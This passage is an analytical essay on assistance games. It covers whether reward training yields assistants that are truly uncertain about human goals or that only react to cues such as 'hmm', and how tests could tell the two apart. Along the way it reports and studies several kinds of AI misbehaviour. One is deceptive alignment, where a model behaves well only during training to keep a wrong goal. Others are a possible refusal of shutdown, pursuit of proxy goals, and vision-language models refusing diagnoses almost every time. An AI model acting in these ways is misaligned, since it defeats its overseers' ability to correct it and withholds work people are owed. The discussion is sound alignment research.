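An agent can earn the maximum reward without keeping track of its full belief about θ. The belief P(θ | h) affects J only through the choice of action, so a policy can merge any beliefs under which the same action is best.

A network could earn the maximum reward in the off-switch game without keeping track of exact probabilities. Suppose an action is worth +10 or −10 to the human, and asking a question reduces the reward by 1. If p is the probability that the action is good, acting is worth 20p − 10, asking is worth 10p − 1 and switching off is worth 0. Acting is best when p is above 0.9, switching off is best when p is below 0.1, and asking is best in between. The network would only need to sort situations into those three groups, so it could treat a probability of 0.2 and one of 0.8 as the same internally.

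The loss would affect the assistant's behavior if the penalty for asking a question rose to 3. Asking would then be best only between 0.3 and 0.7. An assistant with a belief could apply the new penalty to it. One that had kept only the three groups would still ask at 0.8, even if told the new penalty, because it could not tell which situations now belonged in a different group. Varying the penalty during training would make the finer distinctions worth keeping.

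In longer episodes, the agent must also keep track of more than which action is best now. When asking a question reduces reward by 1, the agent should ask if its belief that the action is good is either 0.5 or 0.85. Suppose the human then does something that is 0.8 likely if the action is good and 0.3 likely if it is bad. The beliefs rise to about 0.73 and 0.94, and only the second justifies acting. An agent whose memory had merged the two beliefs could not respond correctly in both cases. An optimal agent may merge two histories only if the same behaviour is best after both, whatever happens next.

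To test whether unneeded distinctions could explain the observed failures, Allchin merged any hidden states that shared the same value and the same best actions at every remaining length of the episode, then scored the probes again. No result changed category, which makes this explanation less likely, although the merging may still have kept some distinctions that the agents didn't need.

The assistant from the previous section that asks whenever it hears "hmm" is the extreme case. That cue alone was enough to pick the best action in training, so the assistant's policy is Bayes-optimal by the theory's standard. A proof that training leads to Bayes-optimal behaviour therefore cannot rule out an assistant that defers in response to a cue, if the cue worked as well as a belief for choosing actions in training.

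### Outside the training distribution

The assistant that listens for "hmm" goes wrong when a person is unclear about the goal but doesn't say "hmm". That combination never occurred in training, so its P(h) was zero and it contributed nothing to J. The assistant could have responded to it in any way and still earned a perfect score. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) explicitly limits its theory in a similar way, covering only new environments that lie within the range of the training distribution.

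After training, a network may stop behaving like a Bayesian, or it may keep behaving like one with assumptions that no longer fit. Suppose every simulated builder wanted a wall or a tower, and a real one wants a bridge. Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero, so even a flawless Bayesian would keep dividing its belief between the wall and the tower, and might grow confident in one of them. To avoid this, the assistant needs a wider range of goals in training, or some way to recognize that none of its hypotheses explains what the person is doing.

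Tests outside the training distribution give mixed results, and most of the shifts are mild. The networks that Mikulik and colleagues trained could handle episodes 50 percent longer than those in training. Kuo and colleagues trained agents on dynamic Tiger with 70 percent accurate reports and tested them, without retraining, on 80 percent accurate ones. The predictive agent's average return was −15.9, close to the best possible, and the reward-only agent's was −25.6. This gap somewhat overstates the benefit of prediction, because the reward-only agent had not mastered the original task either. In another test, agents first trained on oracle bandits whose winning lever was always among the first five. When the winning lever was instead among the other five, the predictive agent learned the new version significantly faster than the reward-only agent, but it still needed more training to do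 so.

One of Allchin's tasks gives a cleaner comparison. Its symbols spell out a binary number, and the hidden state is the remainder when the number so far is divided by five. The agents also saw an extra signal that identified the state one time in ten and was otherwise noise. Agents trained on reward alone reached 90 percent of the best achievable reward, while agents that also had to predict the signal reached 93 percent. On episodes at least twice as long as any in training, the first group reached 61 percent and the second 80 percent. The gap thus grew from 3 percentage points to 19, although the second group's results varied a good deal from run to run.

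Agents have had more trouble with new goals than with longer episodes. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave agents trained on simulated robot-arm tasks the new objective of reaching a hidden target. The targets came from positions that the agents had already visited while exploring, so success did not require unfamiliar movements. When the agents followed reward as they had in training, their success rate stayed near chance. With a different method of inferring the objective, it kept improving well past the horizon used in training. The agents therefore seem to have failed to infer the new goal, but whether they were competently pursuing some other goal, as goal misgeneralization requires, can't be inferred from a success rate near chance.

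### From payouts to people

Training an assistant with a fixed simulated human has the same form as these experiments, with θ as the hidden parameter. The Bayesian argument therefore applies, with the human model π_H replacing the rule that generates payouts. A fully trained assistant should act as if it assumed the human behaves like the simulation and inferred θ from the human's behaviour. Neither Mikulik and colleagues nor Kuo and colleagues tested this, because none of their tasks includes a real or simulated human.

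Applying results from bandits and Tiger to assistance games requires a large extrapolation. In a bandit, the payout is both the reward and evidence about the levers, so an agent gains information while pursuing reward. In an assistance game, the assistant does not observe the reward while it works, since that would reveal θ, and it has to learn about the goal from what the human does. Listening in Tiger and pulling the oracle lever are closer to asking a person a question, and reward-only training failed in the oracle bandit and the hardest version of Tiger.

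The evidence in an assistance game is also harder to summarize. A few counts can summarize a series of lever pulls, because the payouts are independent once the hidden parameters are fixed. But a person's actions depend on the state of the task and on what the assistant has just done, and θ may be an entire Minecraft house. A short list of numbers probably can't summarize the relevant history, so a network would have to approximate the belief, and the simulation test would have no exact Bayesian agent to compare the network with.

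Human behaviour also provides many more cues than slot machine payouts do. Hesitations, apologies and stock phrases may accompany uncertainty in a simulation without reliably indicating it elsewhere. An assistant therefore probably has more ways than a bandit player to earn full reward in training without an estimate of θ that would stay accurate in deployment.

The case for adding a prediction objective carries over better. An assistant that has to predict the human's next action benefits from distinguishing two goals that currently call for the same response, if people with those goals tend to behave differently. AssistanceZero goes further and trains a separate output to predict the goal itself. Allchin's experiments suggest that a prediction objective won't help when its targets are largely random. On two of the easier machines, having the agent predict the mostly random symbols that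 drove them added nothing and sometimes lowered reward. Likewise, predicting a simulated human can teach an assistant about θ only to the extent that the human's behaviour depends on θ, and the assistant learns how the simulated human reveals its goals.

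## Why might training find something else, and what do proponents reply?

Training does not settle what a network will do in situations that never came up, so several AI safety researchers doubt that rewarding a network for good assistance will teach it to be uncertain about what people want. Rohin Shah, a former student of Stuart Russell's and the lead author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, argues as follows:

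1. Deep learning is a search over programs. Each setting of a network's weights amounts to a program, and gradient descent searches for one that scores well.
2. The program that comes out of the search does the thinking when the system is in use.
3. To get the kind of safety that assistance games promise, that program must itself hold uncertainty about what humans want, and reduce it by observing them.
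4. Training constrains only what the program does on the training inputs.
5. Many programs do the same thing on those inputs. Some of them hold uncertainty about what humans want and some don't.

Shah concludes that nobody knows how to make training produce the right kind of program, and that anyone who tries to solve that problem ends up doing much the same work as alignment researchers who don't use assistance games. Shah otherwise thinks well of the framework, finds most of the usual objections to it weak, and would be happy to see more work on it if advanced AI looked likely to come from explicit planning or search. One of those objections is that an ideal assistant might refuse to be switched off. Shah replies that parents who care about a toddler don't kill themselves because the toddler, in a fit of anger, wishes them dead.

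The third premise is slightly stronger than necessary, because a program that behaved correctly in every situation it ever encountered would be safe regardless of its internal workings. But nobody can list those situations in advance, and a program that infers what the human might want is the obvious candidate for handling the unlisted ones.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, has a different doubt, which would apply even to an assistant programmed by hand. He argues that a rule for updating beliefs that is sure to arrive at a good goal is just another way of specifying a good goal, so the hard problem remains and the uncertainty is a distraction. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) relays an exchange about a similar complaint between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of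 the approach. Russell replied that someone who has to find the square root of a trillion-digit number makes real progress by writing down a square-root algorithm and proving it correct. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but denied that anyone knows how to state a rule that works. A trained network adds a further difficulty, because nobody states the rule at all, and whatever the network does to learn about its user is itself a product of training.

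### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Shah's argument leaves open what the wrong program would be like. The best-known account is in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). They call the quantity that training maximizes the base objective. In an assistance game this is J, the average reward over all the goals a human might have. Some trained networks may themselves be optimizers, meaning that they search for actions or plans that score well on an objective represented inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues call this internal objective the mesa-objective, and they first defined inner alignment as the problem of making it match the base objective.

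Many systems do useful things without containing an objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer chose its shape. The assistant that asks whenever it hears "hmm" is closer to the bottle cap than to an optimizer, a program that searches for ways to reach a goal. Shah's argument covers both kinds of program, but optimizers are the greater worry because one with a wrong goal can find ways to reach it that nobody rewarded. Assistance games may even encourage optimizers to develop. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network able to reason about what humans are trying to achieve could reuse the same machinery to pursue its own objectives.

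In the simplest example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward until the agent encounters a maze with blue doors and other red objects. Training on more mazes of the original kind would not teach the agent which goal was intended.

Another example shows that a wrong goal can survive even when the rewards contain enough information to rule it out. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the agent earns reward when the lamp is lit. An agent that wants to press the button and one that wants the lamp on behave identically. The delay before the reward shows that it depends on the lamp, but training scores the agent's behavior, which is the same for either goal. The same could happen in a building game where the simulated human says "good" after every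 correct block. An assistant that seeks praise and one that seeks the right house will place the same blocks, so the reward never separates them, even though it depends only on the blocks. The two assistants would behave differently with a real customer who says "good" out of politeness even when a block is wrong.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training might settle on a stand-in mainly because it saves computation. For example, people avoid stubbing their toes because it hurts. A child whose only goal was to spread its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. People don't need to do that calculation because evolution has already made injuries painful. In an assistance game, the computation to be saved is inferring θ from the human's behaviour afresh in every episode. "Ask after 'hmm'" and "finish whatever shape the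 human has begun" both skip it.

Training may also produce proxies for the human's goal before it produces an estimate of the goal itself. Gradient descent adjusts each part of a network given the current state of the others, so a part that is useful only in combination with many others tends to develop late. An estimate of the human's goal does little to raise the reward of a network that can't yet build anything. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect optimizers to become good at pursuing proxies before they become aligned, if they ever do. If the proxy already earns nearly all the available reward by then, there is little pressure to replace it.

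An agent may also learn to value a means to the intended goal as an end in itself. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use the rule of thumb that networks tend to learn the goals that go along with reward most consistently. They cite an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and used up one key per box. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so keys were always worth having. When the researchers made keys more plentiful than boxes, the agent went on competently collecting keys it could not use. Similarly, an assistant that was always short of information in training might learn to gather it for its own sake, and keep asking a customer about details that don't affect the job.

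Ngo and colleagues list three ways in which a wrong goal can become correlated with reward: the reward is consistently mistaken, the network learns to pursue the mechanism that delivers the reward, or some feature of the training tasks happens to coincide with reward. Training on a known θ removes mistaken rewards but not coincidental features, and a network could in principle learn to pursue the delivery mechanism under any reward.

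### Is a wrong program likely?

The argument so far shows that a wrong program is possible. Hubinger and colleagues argue that most optimizers that do well in training will have a wrong goal, because training can't distinguish the intended goal from many others. But the number of wrong goals doesn't determine how likely training is to produce one. Gradient descent starts from a particular network and moves in small steps, and some programs are much easier to reach than others.

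Ngo and colleagues mention a case in which counting the rules that fit the training data would have given the wrong forecast. OpenAI used human feedback to train InstructGPT, a language model, to follow instructions in English, and it then followed instructions in French as well. The rule "follow instructions if they are in English" fits that training perfectly, as do countless other restricted rules, but the model learned something broader. One possible explanation is that neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their training data, and a goal with fewer restrictions is simpler to represent.

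It is hard to say which kind of assistant a preference for simplicity would favour. A method for finding a path through any maze takes less space to write down than every turn of one long maze, and similarly, a general method of inferring goals may be simpler than a long list of habits. A single habit is simpler still, and Hubinger and colleagues expect that in most cases several wrong goals will be simpler than any right one. I expect the outcome to depend on how many cues an assistant needs to earn full reward. The habit is simple if "hmm" covers everything, but inference may be simpler if the assistant would need fifty cues, each with exceptions.

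Shah's premises therefore show that an assistance-game reward does not guarantee an uncertain assistant, but not that training will probably produce some other kind. That likelihood depends on which programs a network is biased toward learning before reward has any effect.

### How the starting odds matter

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analysed a simple model of how reward chooses between policies. In their model, a network is a mixture of fixed policies. It uses policy i with probability w_i, and that policy earns an average reward of r_i in training. Training leaves the policies alone and changes only the probabilities, each of which depends on an adjustable score η_i. The higher a policy's score relative to the others, the more often the network uses it. Gradient ascent on reward changes the scores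 at this rate:

rate of change of η_i = w_i × (r_i − average reward of the whole mixture)

Barzdukas and colleagues proved two things that hold unless all the policies earn the same reward. Policies that earn less than the maximum gradually disappear. Among those that earn the maximum, any that was more likely at the start gains a growing lead over the less likely ones. The factor w_i in the formula causes this by giving a policy more credit for the same reward when the network uses it more often.

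The effect can be large. Suppose that early in training an assistant tracks its belief about the goal 10 percent of the time, relies on "hmm" 20 percent of the time, and does something useless 70 percent of the time. The two competent policies each earn a reward of 1, and the useless one earns 0. By the formula, when the useless policy has fallen to 1 percent, the "hmm" policy is at about 92 percent and the belief-tracker at about 6.5 percent. The odds favoring the "hmm" policy have risen from 2:1 to about 14:1, although both competent policies earned the same reward throughout.

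If the belief-tracker had started with the 20 percent, it would have won by the same margin, so the proposition gives no reason to expect the wrong policy in particular. The proposition also depends on how the model adjusts its scores. Without the factor w_i, the odds would stay at 2 to 1, but reward does not correct a bad start in either version.

The experiment accompanying the proof concerns policies that earn different rewards. Barzdukas and colleagues took a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, and 375 multiple-choice science questions, and put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each question. They then trained the model to imitate two characters. Alice answers correctly when the label is A and refuses when it is B, while Bob does the reverse. Each character states its name at the start of a reply, which shows which one the model is using. After this training, the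 model used each character about half the time.

Next they trained the model with reward for correct answers, using only questions labelled A. It came to reply as Alice practically every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on questions labelled A and fell from 0.40 to 0 on those labelled B, even though the questions were the same. Training on B had the opposite effect. (Accuracy on A might have been expected to double along with the share of Alice's replies. Barzdukas and colleagues put the discrepancy down to having the model always give its likeliest reply in the accuracy tests. Preliminary runs with random sampling went from 0.30 to 0.60.)

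The model still had the ability to answer the questions labelled B, since their content was identical to that of the questions it was answering under label A. Training on reward had selected a policy that was good in training and useless elsewhere. But Bob earned nothing on questions labelled A, so the reward clearly favored Alice. The mixture also contained no character that answered under both labels, so the experiment can't show how often training on reward would fail to select a policy that generalizes well. For assistance games, the relevant test would have to start from a mixture of belief-tracking and cue-following assistants with the same training score.

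Barzdukas and colleagues call their construction deliberately simple and do not expect it to look much like natural failures. The result does not depend on artificial labels, because accuracy also fell to zero when they replaced A and B with two different sets of exam questions. It also held in three other language models. But in every case the researchers had put the competing policies there themselves, so it is unclear how closely ordinary training resembles these experiments.

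The comparison is most plausible for assistants built from large language models. Some researchers already think of such a model as a mixture of characters learned from human text, and of later training as selecting among them. A model trained on text from both careful consultants and call-centre scripts might well start with some tendency to ask questions out of real doubt and some tendency to ask them out of routine. A network that learns a building game from random weights starts with no such policies, so its habits and inferences have to develop together. A theoretical model with fixed policies leaves that process out.

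### Building the inference in

Proponents of assistance games concede much of this. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, said in an interview on the AXRP podcast that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool. They help describe what a safe interaction would look like, but not how to produce one. In his view, designing a system with current technology as the solution to an assistance game would not, by itself, meaningfully reduce the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI.

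*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) compares rewards to source code and learning algorithms to compilers, which turn code into a running program. The thesis calls for systems "responsive to uncertainty about the principal's true, unobserved, intended goal", where the principal is the person the system works for. In those terms, Shah's complaint concerns the compiler, because one piece of source code can yield several programs that agree on every test case, and only some of them respond to uncertainty.

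One remedy is to write that part of the program by hand. An assistant could compute its belief about θ explicitly and pass it to a planner that compares acting with asking. Neural networks would still do jobs such as recognizing objects and predicting what people do. Russell has defended this possibility. As Astral Codex Ten reports, Russell objected to the claim that nobody knows how to make an AI play an assistance game, because the claim holds only for systems based purely on deep learning. Future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people can program, either because this works better or because developers choose it for safety. Russell's example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which combines a neural network with a conventional search through possible moves. (AssistanceZero, as its name suggests, borrows from that design.)

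An explicit belief would close much of the gap in Shah's argument, since training would not have to produce one. Yudkowsky conceded the point about AlphaZero, but replied that such methods work for precisely defined goals in artificial worlds that the programmers fully understand. Nobody can define most things people want the way the rules of chess define checkmate.

The parts that are still learned can also misgeneralize. Hubinger and colleagues consider a system with a hand-written planner and a network trained to predict reward. They see a real advantage in this design, because training penalizes a wrong prediction even when it happens to lead to good behaviour. But many predictors fit the training data equally well and differ elsewhere, so the original problem returns on a smaller scale. Ngo and colleagues point out that if the learned estimate of reward is biased, improving the planner's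 model of the world makes the system better at pursuing the wrong goal.

Bayesian inference is also a practical obstacle. In the interview, Hadfield-Menell judged that existing methods were not good enough for systems capable enough to be dangerous. Shah gives a similar reason for working on other things, namely that good techniques for handling probabilities over very large sets of possible goals may arrive too late.

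Even exact inference fails if the list of candidate goals leaves out the true one. Hadfield-Menell described experiments with a repeated version of the off-switch game, in which a person picks one of ten actions and the robot decides whether to obey. Robots did well when they considered features that the person didn't care about, because they could eventually rule those out. They did badly when they lacked features the person did care about. A robot missing enough of these might disobey in the first round, and it generally didn't recover. Hadfield-Menell advises that a system should decide whether to obey only if its designers are confident that they have identified the relevant features. Otherwise it should always obey, at least for a long initial period.

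The same point is central to Russell and Yudkowsky's dispute. Yudkowsky argues that an assistant will stop deferring once it expects no more useful evidence, even if its conclusions are badly wrong. Russell replies that the assistant could be certain of a terrible goal only if its initial beliefs gave every better goal a probability of zero. Designers of a hand-built assistant can try to avoid this by starting from a very broad set of goals, but nobody sets the initial beliefs of a trained network, which come from the goals that occurred in training.

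### Varying the goals and the humans

A less drastic remedy is to keep the learned program and make its training more varied. If some mazes have blue doors, "reach something red" no longer earns full reward. If some simulated humans say "hmm" when they know what they want, and others never say it, the habit of asking after "hmm" loses reward too. Variety adds what Abdel Sadek and colleagues call distinguishing situations. They prove that a wrong policy can come within ε of the best reward, but this result becomes weaker as ε grows.

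Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of why variety might also favour working things out on the spot over fixed habits. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which calls for different behaviour. Training has a total amount of effort P to spend. It can tune habits for each situation, or it can spend f(x) on giving the network the ability to do x units of searching for itself. The total optimization that each situation receives is then

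(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose each unit of search ability takes 10 units of training effort. With 5 kinds of situation, the same effort could provide 2 units of tuning for each kind instead of one unit of search ability, so habits are the better use of it. With 20 kinds, it could provide only half a unit each, so search is better. An assistant that encounters only a few human goals can manage with a routine for each, but one that encounters thousands may gain more from working out what the current human wants.

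Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model is crude, and it covers only whether a network will search, not what it will search for. Training on varied mazes might produce an excellent planner that still pursues the wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues expect a wider range of tasks to remove many, but not all, accidental correlations with reward. Their example is acquiring resources, which helps with so many tasks that it would still tend to earn reward in any ordinary mixture of them.

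Assistance games also have regularities that persist across training. In nearly any simulation a developer is likely to write, the human answers when asked, tells the truth, and wants something the simulation can represent. Developers can vary the regularities they have thought of, but they may not know about others that all their simulated humans share.

An assistant and a simulated human that learn together can develop a private code, which is another reason to vary the human during training. Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a person in a maze who ignores the maze and spells out a goal in binary by stepping left and right. Such a code can convey almost anything, but a partner who reads it differently can do unlimited damage. An assistant that assumes only that people tend to do what they want learns less from each step but works better with people it hasn't trained with. Training with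 many different humans pushes an assistant towards this more robust strategy, though it makes the assistant somewhat less efficient with any one of them.

### Relying on correction during use

Training may not have to get everything right the first time. Hadfield-Menell observes that only academics collect their data, stop training and run a final test. Companies keep adjusting their systems as the world and their own aims change, and assistance games treat this ongoing oversight as part of the problem to be solved. If an assistant asks too few questions, its developers can notice and retrain it.

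Barzdukas and colleagues built a case in which training fixed each failure after it was found but did not prevent the next one. They labelled questions with years from 2024 to 2027 and trained a model to imitate three policies, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. At first the model used the 2024 policy 78 percent of the time. Reward training on questions from 2025 moved it to the 2025 policy (81 percent), and further training on questions from 2026 moved it to the 2026 policy (96 percent). Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout.

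It had little chance of doing otherwise, since all three policies refused such questions. In practice, repeated corrections might well teach a network the general lesson. But the experiment shows that a run of successful repairs is weak evidence of how a network will behave in the next new situation, because a policy of behaving well only in the kinds of case people have already corrected would produce the same record.

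Correction also requires someone to notice the mistake. People complain when an assistant annoys them with unnecessary questions. But when it fails to ask a question it should have asked, they notice only after it has done the wrong thing, such as building the wrong house, and sometimes not even then. Hadfield-Menell gives the example of Facebook, which could measure how much time people spent on the site but not how much they regretted it. Companies can take a long time to discover such an omission, and longer to fix the system.

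Corrections that go through the assistant itself risk circularity, because developers would be relying on its deference to repair a flaw in its deference. If it learned to stop when a simulated human typed "stop", it may carry on when a real person objects in different words. Retraining from outside avoids this problem, unless the assistant behaves well only during training. Hubinger and colleagues call that possibility deceptive alignment, in which an optimizer with a wrong goal behaves as intended during training in order to keep the goal. Such an assistant would ask and defer whenever it should during training, so developers could not detect the problem from its record of deference.

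### Is approximate uncertainty good enough?

Russell also maintains that an assistant need not be perfect. If its final idea of what humans want were 0.1 percent off, he argues, people would still get at least 99.9 percent of the value they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve unaided. This follows if "0.1 percent off" refers to lost value, but not necessarily if it refers to how much of the goal the assistant has wrong. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives general conditions under which optimizing any fixed but incomplete account of someone's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses. The omitted items compete with the included ones for the same resources, and a strong optimizer shifts all of those resources to the included ones.

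Errors in the degree of uncertainty are easier to tolerate. When an action is worth +10 or −10 and asking a question lowers the payoff by 1, as before, the assistant should act without asking only if it is more than 90 percent sure the action is good. An assistant that is 95 percent sure when the evidence supports only 80 percent will act when it should have asked, and will do worse by 1 unit on average than if it had asked. If the bad outcome is instead worth −1,000, acting without asking is best only above 99.9 percent, so the same overconfident assistant asks and its error does no harm. High stakes therefore leave a wide margin for error, as long as the assistant takes them into account and does not become nearly certain. If it were 99.95 percent sure when the evidence supports 95 percent, it would act and do worse by 49 units on average than if it had asked.

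This is a good defence of an assistant that weighs a rough belief against the stakes. It doesn't work for one that listens for "hmm", because that assistant would treat a possible loss of 1,000 the same as a possible loss of 10.

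## How can asking out of uncertainty be told from reacting to cues?

Training may contain very few situations where asking out of uncertainty and reacting to a cue lead to different behaviour, so a tester has to create such situations to tell the two apart.

Suppose an office assistant receives the request "Send the file to Sam." Half the time the address book contains one Sam, so the request is clear. The other half it contains two, and the person is equally likely to mean either. Sending the file to the right Sam gives a reward of 1, and sending it to the wrong one gives −1. Asking "Which Sam?" subtracts 0.2 from the reward and always gets a true answer. People say "hmm" in 95 percent of ambiguous requests and 5 percent of clear ones.

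An assistant that tracks its belief about the intended Sam asks when there are two and sends the file when there is one. It earns 0.8 on ambiguous requests and 1 on clear ones, for an average of 0.90. A cue-follower, which asks only when it hears "hmm", does almost as well:

- Two Sams and a "hmm" (47.5 percent of requests): it asks and earns 0.8.
- Two Sams and no "hmm" (2.5 percent): it guesses and earns 0 on average.
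- One Sam and a "hmm" (2.5 percent): it asks needlessly and earns 0.8.
- One Sam and no "hmm" (47.5 percent): it sends the file and earns 1.

These add up to an average of 0.875. An assistant that never asked would average 0.50 and one that always asked would average 0.80, so asking on the cue alone achieves about 94 percent of the possible gain from asking. The assistant that follows the cue and the one that asks out of uncertainty behave differently on only 5 requests in 100, so training has little basis for favoring one over the other.

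If the assistants then move to an office where nobody says "hmm", the belief-tracker still averages 0.90, but the cue-follower drops to 0.50. The cue-follower drops much less, to 0.80, in an office where people say "hmm" before every request.

Reacting to "hmm" would be right if the assistant could see one Sam and had no way to check for another. The visible Sam would then be the right one with probability 0.525 after a "hmm" and 0.975 without one, and a perfect Bayesian would ask after every "hmm" and at no other time. The cue-follower's mistake is to keep reacting to "hmm" even after the address book has resolved the uncertainty.

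### Five tests

The tests follow from comparing the value of sending the file now with the value of asking first. Let p be the probability the assistant assigns to the more likely Sam, and c the penalty for asking a question. Sending the file now is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, and asking first is worth 1 − c. Asking is better when p is below 1 − c/2, which is 0.9 at the original penalty. *Value of Information* (2026) gives the same rule in general form for language-model agents, which should ask when the expected improvement in the decision exceeds the penalty for asking.

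| Test | Situation | Belief-tracker | Cue-follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue without ambiguity | One Sam, "hmm" | Sends, earns 1 | Asks, earns 0.8 |
| Ambiguity without the cue | Two Sams, no "hmm" | Asks, earns 0.8 | Guesses, earns 0 |
| Changed price | Two Sams, "hmm", a question costs 1.2 | Guesses, earns 0 | Asks, earns −0.2 |
| Evidence over several turns | Two Sams, "hmm", then two hints that favour the same Sam | Sends, earns 0.88 | Asks, earns 0.8 |
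| Changed prior | Two Sams, "hmm", one of whom gets 95 percent of files | Sends to that Sam, earns 0.9 | Asks, earns 0.8 |

If the penalty for asking is 1.2, an assistant that asks gets a reward of −0.2 even though it then sends the file to the right person, so it would do better to pick the recipient by coin toss. With that penalty, the belief-tracker would average 0.50 over the whole mixture of requests and the cue-follower 0.375.

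Suppose each hint is four times as likely to come up if the person means the Sam it points to than if they mean the other. One hint raises p from 0.5 to 0.8, which is still low enough to justify a question. A second raises it to about 0.94, high enough for the belief-tracker to send the file. If a third hint points to the other Sam, p falls back to 0.8 and the belief-tracker should ask. A habit of asking once and then acting would not produce this change from sending to asking.

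Changing the penalty for asking or changing the prior is a fair test only if the assistant can detect the change. If every question in training carried a penalty of 0.2, training did not reward the network for reading the penalty, and it may keep asking at 1.2 even though its belief about Sam is sound. A tester can vary the penalty during training and then try values outside that range. The first two tests in the table don't have this problem, since the address book already contains everything the assistant needs.

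### Separating the cue from the ambiguity

Gopher asked a redundant question about 6 + 2, where the cue to ask was present but nothing was ambiguous. Shah and colleagues' prompt included example dialogues with two unknowns each, which fitted "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least once, then answer" equally well. The prompt also stated that the computer gives the answer once it knows all the values, which should have favoured the first rule.

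The researchers then measured how likely Gopher was to continue with a question or with an answer, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns. Gopher tended to ask a question even when there were no unknowns. In one example, it asked for the value of 6, and after the user supplied it, added 6 and 2 correctly. Someone who had tested only expressions with unknowns would have missed this and concluded that Gopher asked because it lacked information. Because this behaviour came from examples in the prompt and not from gradient training, it can't show how often training on an assistance-game reward would lead to the wrong rule.

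The order of answer options can also be a cue. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) showed six vision-language models pictures of a simulated robot failing at a task. The models had to pick the cause from a list that included "cannot be determined". Some refused to name a cause in nearly every case, which looked like caution. The researchers then moved "cannot be determined" from the end of the list to the beginning. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type tested, the refusal rate fell from between 78 and 100 percent to between 0 and 6 percent, although the pictures were the same. Two models from the same family still refused to diagnose failed grasps however the list was arranged.

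Other cues include the movements of a partner that the agent has learned to follow and the mere presence of retrieved text in a language model's input.

### Changing what a question costs

The clearest test so far that deducts points for asking comes from You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*. They gave seven open-weight language models 2,291 multiple-choice questions. For each question, a model could answer alone or consult an expert of stated accuracy for a stated deduction. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned 0, whether it came from the model or the expert. At the largest deduction, 1.5 points, consulting the expert left the model with at most −0.5, which is worse than answering wrongly alone, so a model could rule out asking without judging its confidence.

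All seven models still asked, at rates from 21 to 94 percent. In four of them, raising the penalty for asking from zero to 0.1 points made asking more common, by 12 to 14 percentage points. The expert's stated accuracy had little effect. Based on the models' measured confidence, raising it from 60 to 95 percent when there was no penalty should have increased the rate of asking by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from −4 to +6 percentage points.

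Yet the same models did ask more when they were less confident in their own answers. They fit neither column of the table, because their asking depended on uncertainty but barely on the cost of asking or how good the answer would be. A researcher who looked only at confidence would have overestimated how well the models judged when to ask.

Poor arithmetic explains part of this. In a numerical version of the task, the models picked the better option 59 to 69 percent of the time when they had to work out the expected scores, and 83 to 99.7 percent of the time when the prompt supplied them. But in the question-answering task, supplying the expected score of consulting the expert did not fix how the models responded to the penalty for asking. The seven models were also fairly small and ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In a wider comparison of 46 models, including commercial ones,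 28 failed the test because they clearly asked on more than 5 percent of questions when the penalty made asking the worse option.

Pathak and Krishna found a similar insensitivity to the penalty for asking in their robot task. A correct repair carried a penalty of 1, a wrong one added 10, and a question to a simulated human carried a penalty of 1, 3, 6 or 10. Given their measured accuracy, the models should have asked when the penalty for asking was below about 5.3 and acted on their own diagnosis when it was higher. Three of the six models asked in every episode at every penalty they were told, and another asked in 19 to 29 percent of episodes at each penalty. With only 35 or 36 test episodes for each kind of failure, the experiment could have missed small responses to the penalty, but not a switch from always asking to never asking.

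A tester can also change how much reward a mistake loses. Suppose a file sent to the wrong Sam can be recalled and sent to the right one for a total loss of 0.3. A guess then has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, and the belief-tracker should stop asking about the two Sams, even though it is as unsure as before.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues ran a test of this kind in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026). They set up question answering as an assistance game and built an assistant called REVOIR. It uses a language model to propose possible intentions, weight them by how well they fit the conversation, and simulate the user's answer to a possible question. REVOIR asks only if the simulated improvement outweighs the burden of asking. When the researchers let users correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer questions,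 and the total of questions and corrections also fell. Both numbers rose with every other method they compared, including one fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions.

REVOIR shows that an assistant working in ordinary language can pass the test. But its belief and its comparison of prices are written into the program, so its success isn't evidence of what training produces.

### Evidence that builds up

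In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) trained language models on a task very close to the Sam example. A customer in a simulated shop refers to an item, and the assistant either names the item or asks about one of its attributes, such as price or brand. Naming the right item gives a reward of 1, naming a wrong one gives −1, and each question subtracts 0.1. The assistant sees a list of candidate items, which contains only one item when the request is clear.

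The length of that list is a perfect cue for whether to ask a first question, so only requests that need two or more questions show whether the assistant is tracking what the answers have ruled out. Those requests made up about 9 percent of the test set.

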